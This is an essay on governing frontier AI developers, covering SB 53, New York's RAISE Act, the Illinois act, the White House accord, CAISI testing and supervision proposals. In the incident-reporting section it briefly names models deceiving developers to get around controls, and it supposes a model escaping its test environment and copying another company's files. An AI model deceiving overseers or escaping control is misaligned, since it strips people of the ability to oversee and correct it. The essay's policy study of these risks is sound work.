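| Likely remedy | A better test or committee | A right of access, an outside veto, a penalty |

*Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance* (Hohma, Boch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference. The paper adopts a definition of risk governance that includes a "complex web of actors", but its evidence comes from workshops with AI practitioners. Of the 18 people in the first workshop, including three organisers, eight worked in academia and ten in the private sector. The result was a list of qualities that a good risk management method should have, such as transparency and a long-term outlook. Workshops like these are a sensible way to learn what practitioners need, but a group without regulators can say little about what regulators would do with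 the method.

*Jurisprudential Definition and Optimization Paths for AI Accountability System*, a Chinese legal article, argues that research that considers only the ethics of the technology or only legal regulation leaves unresolved who is responsible. It proposes combining government supervision, industry self-regulation and public oversight.

Saeri and colleagues used a method closer to the external view. They collected public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts.

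Of the 100 largest companies, 32% didn't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics, a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, although the experts rated it among the most severe risks. Companies whose role made them most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it than other companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

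A company can manage a risk without mentioning it, so these figures don't measure how well companies control AI. The sample also excluded several leading developers because they weren't publicly traded at the time. The silence about competition is still informative, because a researcher who started from the companies' own lists of risks would probably have left competition out.

### One test result under three arrangements

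Suppose a frontier developer tests an unreleased model on exercises in breaking into a company's network. The developer's safety framework sets the threshold at success in half of all attempts, and the model succeeds in three out of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, so the model may be on either side of the threshold. Forty more attempts would take three weeks. If the model's success rate across all fifty attempts were still 30%, the plausible range would narrow to 19–44%, which is entirely below the threshold.

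A competitor is about to release a similar model. The risk manager wants to run the extra attempts and the product lead wants to release now. The safety committee is split, so the chief executive decides.

Under self-regulation, the chief executive weighs three weeks of lost sales against a danger that may not exist and would mostly fall on other people. The company releases the model on schedule and tells staff to watch for misuse. It reports publicly that the model scored below the threshold. This is true, but nobody outside the company learns that the test had only ten attempts or that the risk manager objected. An internal auditor may find no breach, because the framework doesn't specify how many attempts a test needs.

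Under a mandatory disclosure law, the company must publish its test results before release and faces penalties for misleading statements. The chief executive can still release the model, but the company's lawyers will ask whether "below the threshold" fairly describes three successes in ten attempts, and the company may run extra attempts to avoid publishing an awkward figure. If it publishes the figure, researchers can criticise it and customers can ask questions. A court can later compare what the company knew with what it said.

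Requiring a company to publish every result can also backfire by giving it a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. Disclosure won't do much if nobody understands the published figure or if the penalty is small compared with the profit from an early release.

Suppose the company now has to show its results, before release, to a supervisor with the power to intervene. The supervisor can demand the test records, interview the risk manager and order the extra attempts. If those attempts put the success rate near 60%, the supervisor can require stronger safeguards before release. The company loses less business by waiting three weeks if its competitor answers to the same supervisor. The risk manager also has more influence, because the chief executive knows that the supervisor may ask what the risk manager advised.

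Supervision can also fail. The supervisor may lack staff who understand the company's records, or may trust the company without checking them. Officials may delay a harmless model because they expect more blame for an attack than for a delay. If the company's testers designed the exercises badly, the supervisor receives the same misleading results as the chief executive.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares company policies with government rules. China is the closest real example in the study. It requires a government licence for generative AI services, although many of the risks on its list concern political and social content.

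### What AIR 2024 found by comparing both sides

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read the documents line by line, without using language models, and identified 314 specific risks. They sorted these into 45 broader categories to compare documents that used different words for the same risk.

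Most of the company documents were rules on what customers may do with a model. The researchers deliberately left out safety frameworks, so the comparison does not cover how developers decide whether to release a model.

Comparing government and company policies revealed a gap that no company's policy would have shown on its own. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned against uses that undermine workers, such as undue surveillance, but none of the company policies covered this category. In other areas, the companies went further than the governments. The EU's AI Act, for example, attached mandatory requirements to only seven categories. The researchers conclude that governments could add some requirements without creating extra work for companies that already prohibit the same uses.

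The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the only companies in the study that said they served mainland China, covered more than 90% of the categories in China's rules for generative AI services. Four categories, including disruption of the social order, appeared only in these two companies' policies. This fits the idea that companies adapt their policies to local law, but two companies are too few to prove it.

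A policy can cover a category without controlling the risk. Both companies' policies omitted advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, and both companies used disclaimers to tell users to "bear all risks" of using the service. Wider coverage isn't always desirable, because some of the Chinese categories, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. The comparison is now historical, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and companies often revise their policies, but it remains a useful example of the method.

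### Objections to the external view

One objection is that the external view covers the rules that apply to a company and how the company then behaves, but not how people inside the company turn those rules into behavior.

The best evidence that the internal view is incomplete comes from research inside companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These workers had little authority over products and relied on personal relationships and the support of senior leaders. They could get product teams to make changes by pointing to regulation or by presenting an ethical problem as a product flaw. Outside rules therefore affected who won arguments inside the company.

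Ahlawat and colleagues also found that this tactic worked only for a narrow range of concerns. Issues that neither mattered to regulators nor made the product look worse were much harder to raise. The interviewees were describing their own influence, and they worked on ethics generally, so staff who test frontier models for severe risks may have a different experience. The objection applies to external studies that never look inside a company, but not to the external view itself, since a study of how a regulator and a company interact can include the company's staff.

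There is some evidence that outside duties can change behaviour, though others may argue that culture and competence decide outcomes regardless of the rules. In the hacking example, a team that wanted to find problems would have run the extra attempts without an order. But Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to start reporting them in their annual reports.

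The comparison with AI is imperfect because companies can measure emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. A law can require a company to run more tests, but it can't ensure that the testers are competent. This objection largely holds and is a good reason to keep studying internal controls.

The most serious objection to the external view is that outsiders know too little to judge. Saeri and colleagues faced this problem. Their 539 documents contain only what companies chose to publish, and when they sent their findings to 173 companies for correction, only 16 responded.

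Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, explain that people can make a released model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing power. Developers try to anticipate this but can't predict every use. Deployers, independent researchers and security agencies may therefore know things about a model's risks that its developer doesn't.

This reply is good for models already in use but weak for unreleased ones. Before release, the developer has nearly all the evidence, and an outsider who can't demand the test records has to rely on the developer's account of them.

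## Rules that leave the method to companies

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own risk management plans. This is management-based regulation, which is law that makes a company plan and run its own risk management without prescribing the measures. Legislators who prescribed safeguards for an unreleased model would be doing so for a system they had never seen.

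Two older kinds of rule give companies less discretion than management-based rules do. A prescriptive rule tells a company what to do or avoid. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on race as an input to AI models. A performance-based rule specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A regulator could, for example, require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other car's brakes. A management-based rule leaves both the steps and the result to the company. California's law requires a developer to decide how it will recognise a dangerous model and what it will do about one, but the developer may still comply if it decides badly.

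A ban on using race in a model can easily fail to prevent discrimination, because the model can still rely on zip codes that correlate with race. A blunt ban may also make the discrimination harder for the developer to notice. A braking test for vehicles works better because everyone agrees what brakes are for. Chatbots have no equivalent test because customers use them for very different purposes, such as writing a wedding speech or looking for security holes in a bank's network.

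### The case for a leash

Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that the law should make companies keep AI on a leash. They object to the popular idea that AI needs "guardrails", because a guardrail is fixed beside a road that somebody has already mapped. A leash leaves room to explore, but it works only while someone keeps overseeing the AI.

They argue that to write a design standard or a safety test, a regulator has to generalise about a fairly stable class of products that cause a known problem for known reasons. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and developers keep changing them. Developers also know more about their systems than regulators do.

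The harms vary just as much. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. A London coroner found that social media, with its algorithmic recommendations, contributed to a 14-year-old girl's suicide. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. No single technical standard would probably have prevented all three, but a duty to look for foreseeable harms could have applied to each company.

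Coglianese and Crum set the condition that the law must make managers and engineers stay vigilant through training, validation and testing. They accept that performance tests still make sense for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as braking.

The Arizona crash shows how demanding the first condition is. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but couldn't determine what she was. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. A regulator who checked only that the company had assigned someone to watch the road would have found no problem.

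The variety of AI uses is also a weaker reason to leave the method to frontier developers than to AI companies in general. A law covering a handful of companies and a few kinds of catastrophe doesn't have to deal with film recommendations and cancer screening as well. The speed of change and the regulator's lack of knowledge are better reasons.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, a bill called SB 1047, in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill's two main parts would have required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. After the veto, an expert group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

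The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires companies to have plans but does not impose a duty of reasonable care. Under such a duty, a court could have judged whether a company's plan was good enough.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a "frontier AI framework", the act's term for a safety framework with legal force. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A hospital or bank that only uses a model has no duties under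 these provisions.

The act also limits which risks the framework has to cover. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind the act lists. The list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. It includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If an attacker stayed in charge and the model merely helped them break into a power company's network, the incident might therefore fall outside the definition, even if the blackout killed hundreds of people.

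The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. Four concern decisions about a model: setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choosing the safeguards that follow from them, reviewing both before release or extensive internal use, and using outside assessors. Another three are securing unreleased model weights (the learned values that make up a model), responding to critical safety incidents, and handling the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The last three concern the framework itself: how it draws on national, international and industry standards, when the company updates it, and what internal arrangements ensure that staff carry it out.

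"Approaches" is a weak verb, and the act doesn't say how high a threshold may be or how many tests a company must run. A company could arguably address outside assessment by writing that it brings in assessors when it sees fit.

The company may also change its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a company removed an unconditional pause commitment from its framework, as Anthropic did from its voluntary policy in February 2026, SB 53 would require it to explain the change but not to get anyone's permission. The explanation could appear after the change took effect.

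The act has no approval step, so California cannot reject a framework for being too lax. The attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes no compliant framework, misleads people about it or fails to follow it. A framework that skipped one of the ten matters would presumably not comply, but one that covered all ten with poor judgement probably would.

The attorney general could not sue the developer whose model succeeded in three out of ten hacking exercises on the ground that its threshold of half is too high or that ten attempts are too few. But if the developer's framework had promised fifty attempts, running only ten would be a violation. The act therefore gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer a framework without specific numbers.

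A company can also keep a voluntary framework alongside the one the law requires, as OpenAI does. The duty to comply applies to the framework published under the act, so a promise made only in the voluntary one may not bind the company. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

### Trust, and how much verification

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the act provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

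In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a more favourable account of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It presents the act as an answer to a dilemma. If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 makes companies produce some of that evidence while letting them design their own safeguards. In this account, government bodies then verify what the companies say.

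The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The act gives officials documents to compare with a company's conduct, protects employees who report dangers, and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't set up inspections. Singer and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

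They also point to early choices that will shape how the law works for years, including which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports. The level of detail is the hardest to get right. With a short framework, a company can adopt better tests quickly, but outsiders can't tell when it has broken the framework. Adding detail makes violations easier to spot, but the framework then goes out of date and may show attackers how the safeguards work.

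California's agencies have few ways to settle how detailed a company's framework must be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general write rules, while the final one has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Those recommendations, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after, cover who counts as a frontier developer, not what a good framework contains. For now, the attorney general can influence the level of detail mainly by choosing which companies to sue.

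People in this field also move between the parties. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't discredit the report.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework duty lists the same ten matters as California's but uses a different verb. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that writes a few general sentences about its thresholds would have a harder time defending them in New York. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) nevertheless describes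 the duty as using the same language as California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical.

New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office may require companies to send it their frameworks, and it may add reporting or publication requirements that it thinks will improve safety and transparency. The act doesn't expressly let the office reject a threshold as too high, but the office could require enough detail for other people to see that a threshold is too high. No California agency can require that detail by regulation.

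The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's wording and requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the same ten matters. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, and comes with a yearly outside audit that neither California nor New York requires.

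Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three acts amount to a national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states. Large developers will probably write one framework for the whole country. If they do, the detail New York requires could also benefit readers in California.

### Regulating the company and not the model

All three states use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models and developers the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is a mistake and that coverage should depend on characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing.

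Training compute was a reasonable stand-in for danger while bigger training runs reliably produced more capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more time on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less compute than the threshold, so a law based on training compute would not have covered it. As compute gets cheaper, the same threshold will also cover models that nobody regards as dangerous.

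Training compute is also hard to count. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate that data counts. The same question arises when training runs crash and restart. And if a covered model produces a more efficient design, a new model with that design might be more capable but still fall below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

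SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. It doesn't mention practice material or failed runs. The law already goes partway toward the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because its revenue test and its duties on governance and security apply to the company. But the required framework only has to cover the company's frontier models, so a small, highly capable model can be left out even when the law covers its developer.

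Under the revenue test, a new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model without being a "large" developer. A spending test would cover that laboratory but miss someone who finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. This second gap seems less serious for now, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier and put the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

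Rules for companies can also cover failures that aren't the fault of any particular model, such as leaking a valuable training method or failing to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. Financial and insurance law already focuses on companies because risky products in those industries also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be. They think the main purpose, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and later moved to OpenAI.

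### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
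2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

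The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

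The accord and SB 53 cover different parts of the work.

| Job | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Nobody | Each company, in its framework |
| Build the controls | Companies | Companies |
| Produce information | Companies and auditors, for the board | Companies, for the public and the state |
| Check it | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Attorney general, if something prompts a case |
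| Penalise failure | Nobody | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Compensate harm | Nobody | Nobody, though other law still applies |

The companies will write minimum standards for their controls and have agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. The first row still has "Nobody" because the accord doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. In practice, each company will go on deciding for itself.

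The accord demands more outside checking than SB 53 does, because it commits companies to hiring an auditor, while SB 53 requires them only to describe how they approach outside assessment. If the companies keep their promises, they will also fill the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in internal audit and board risk committees.

The two documents could also affect each other. A company that falsely claimed to have kept the accord might break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which could give a voluntary promise some legal force. The accord could also shape the standards used under the law, because SB 53 has companies explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and six of those companies meet under the accord to decide what those practices are. Employers' grievance procedures became part of employment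 law in much the same way.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board with its own powers could do some of the work the accord leaves undone.

### Whether required planning works

The best evidence on required planning comes from older fields. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories study how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use or release less. The laws let each factory choose its own measures. Massachusetts, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

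In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside those states. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than other plants. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The difference in releases lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

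A 30% reduction is impressive for a law that mainly requires people to think and write. But states that passed such laws may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the laws may not have caused all of it. The data also came from the factories' own reports to a federal register. Plants didn't have to report a chemical if they used less than a certain amount of it, so some of the decline could be a decline in reporting.

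The fading has at least two plausible explanations. Factories may have run out of cheap improvements, which would be less of a worry for AI because each new model brings new problems to find. Or the yearly plan may have become routine paperwork, which would be just as likely to happen with AI. In that case, frontier developers' plans would deserve the closest reading several years after the laws took effect, when most people had stopped paying attention.

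The effect may be smaller in AI. A factory can save money when it discovers it is wasting solvent, but a developer that finds its model is good at hacking faces extra safeguards and a delayed release. However, California requires companies to follow their plans, which Massachusetts did not do.

### Who should write the test

Critics of management-based regulation say it lets companies set and apply their own standards. A developer chooses the threshold, designs the tests, judges the results and can revise the threshold afterwards. The state checks, at most, whether the developer followed its own procedures. Power's criticism of auditors who examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work also applies here.

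Defenders of such rules usually reply that regulators don't know enough to write better ones. Coglianese and Crum make this point about AI in general, and it is hard to dispute for frontier models. Even Campos and colleagues, who favour numerical limits, can't say how likely damage is at a given test score. A regulator who today capped a model's success rate on some set of hacking exercises at 40% would be guessing. Developers would also start training models for those exercises, soon making the scores less informative.

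This is a good reason to let companies design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should live with, because that decision doesn't depend on knowing how to train a model. A government could set the limit, as aviation regulators do, even before anyone can measure the risk precisely. Developers would then have to explain why they believe they meet it.

A regulator doesn't need to be able to write a good plan to reject a bad one. A building inspector who isn't an architect can still reject drawings that show no fire escape. An official with modest technical training could see that a company's framework omits how many times staff will repeat a test, or that it lets the executive in charge of the release waive the result. Some staff at public institutes that test models could spot subtler faults.

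But a company with an approved framework will cite the approval when something goes wrong, and judges who deferred to employers' antidiscrimination policies might well defer to a state-approved framework. If the official who approved it didn't really understand it, the public would be worse off than with no approval. New York's office could reduce this risk by requiring companies to supply missing details without endorsing the rest of the framework.

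## How governments find out what companies know

To reject a bad safety plan, an official first needs to know the company's test results. Governments can learn these from reports that companies publish, from incident reports and whistleblowers, from tests by public institutes, and from continuing supervision. Supervisors can ask for the records they want instead of relying on what a company chooses to publish. In the United States, officials still depend mostly on what frontier developers decide to tell them.

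### Published reports

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. In that report, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The public gets this summary rather than the company's full test records. Researchers and rival companies can compare the summary with other developers' reports, and a court can later compare it with what the company knew.

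In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology reviews line by line a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan considers published reports the easiest part of the proposal to introduce, because companies and states have already written usable templates. But the developer would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to withhold as a trade secret or security risk. An auditor who checked whether the developer had followed its framework might not notice what the report left out.

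Khan suggests a fixed list of contents, an official who settles disputes over redactions, and a confidential, unredacted copy for a regulator. By comparing that copy with the redacted one, the regulator could see whether the company had removed a dangerous hacking technique or just the awkward fact that it ran only ten attempts. SB 53 requires a company to explain its redactions where it can and to keep the unredacted version for five years, but doesn't require it to send that version to anyone.

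### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report incidents to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

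The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California's has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

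Suppose a model escapes its test environment and copies another company's files, but nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer has to report this only if the model deceived the developer and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is also the first to judge whether these conditions are met. Even if they aren't, the event would be a very useful warning for officials.

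Khan expects the same difficulty at the federal level. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Khan also points out that a developer can't observe what happens to a model once anyone can download its weights, so incident reporting largely misses open models.

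California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so the public learns little from the reports directly. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the office acted.

Whistleblowers can report information that a company has chosen not to disclose. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and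 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover workers in any industry and use a similar test of substantial and specific danger. This test suits an employee who has found a serious hazard better than one who suspects the company hasn't looked hard enough. In the hacking example, the risk manager wanted forty more attempts because nobody knew whether the model was over the threshold, so she would struggle to show that the danger was specific. A detailed framework helps whistleblowers as well as regulators. If the company's framework had promised fifty attempts, the risk manager could report a violation.

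### Testing by public institutes

A public institute can produce its own evidence instead of relying on the company's. The US testing centre, CAISI, is now officially called CAISSI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

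Each agreement determines what the testers may see. They get access to a model, often before its release, and whatever information the developer is willing to share about its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute works similarly. Developers have sometimes given its staff versions with safeguards switched off, so that they can measure what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. Both institutes report their findings to the developer and to other parts of government. Neither can demand access to a model or block its release.

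This arrangement works well when a developer wants help. Government testers know things about cyberattacks and weapons that a company may not, and a developer can fix a flaw more easily if it hears about it before release. The arrangement works badly when the developer disagrees with the result or is in a hurry. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

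CAISI's duties add to that pressure. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. One agency can evaluate firms sceptically and also advocate for them, but the two duties will sometimes conflict.

An Associated Press investigation in November 2026 raised doubts about the centre's independence from the White House as well. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same story, adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble noticing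 such a change if the centre keeps its findings private.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
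2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

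The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can decline at any step. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The process could still do some good, even if nobody has the power to delay the model. With a month's warning, a power company that was a trusted partner could use the model to find security flaws in its own network before attackers had one like it. The same order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, which would also help without a delay.

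In August the US administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official who announced this gave no immediate details about the measures or how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Axios reported that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still not public on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, 2026).

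The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The lawsuit was continuing in mid-September.

It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because developers who saw them could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them too. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know who receives the results, how long the government keeps them or what happens after a bad result.

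The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they might be better at finding technical errors than at giving the department unwelcome conclusions.

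### An evaluation that can't block a release

OpenAI's June proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

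Suppose CAISI ran fifty attempts on the model from the hacking example, found a success rate near 60% and recommended stronger safeguards. The company could release the model anyway and publish its reasons, though the evaluation might still influence customers, insurers and courts. If two other developers had submitted models the same month and CAISI had finished only ten attempts by the deadline, the company could release the model before anyone knew the success rate.

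Khan's main criticism is that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A bill that two members of Congress were drafting at the time implied funding of about $100 million a year. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but the centre would have to compete with AI companies for people who can design them.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because a single agency that could veto releases might hold up useful and harmless models. Khan's alternative is a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late. This seems better than automatic permission, because the company would still know its maximum wait. An extension wouldn't help if CAISI finished on time and the company ignored the result. Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

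Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors for other checks. Governments use private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials could assess them directly, so companies wouldn't be paying their own assessors.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace the states' frontier safety laws. If Congress did this before CAISI had the methods and staff it needed, developers would not be subject to any working frontier safety law, state or federal.

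The proposal remains a company's blueprint. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still urging the Trump administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

### The case for supervisors

Supervisors can get information from a company without waiting for it to publish something or invite them in. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would ban companies from using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model unless they submit to supervision. Developers would regularly report on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings.

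Supervisors could also choose how to respond. They might start by advising a company informally or passing on a safety practice that worked elsewhere. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or require changes, and in an extreme case revoke a licence. Wills argues that this suits a field in which governments don't yet know which rules to write, because officials can build expertise without imposing rigid rules too early. Companies would have a reason to be frank, since cooperation could earn them lighter oversight.

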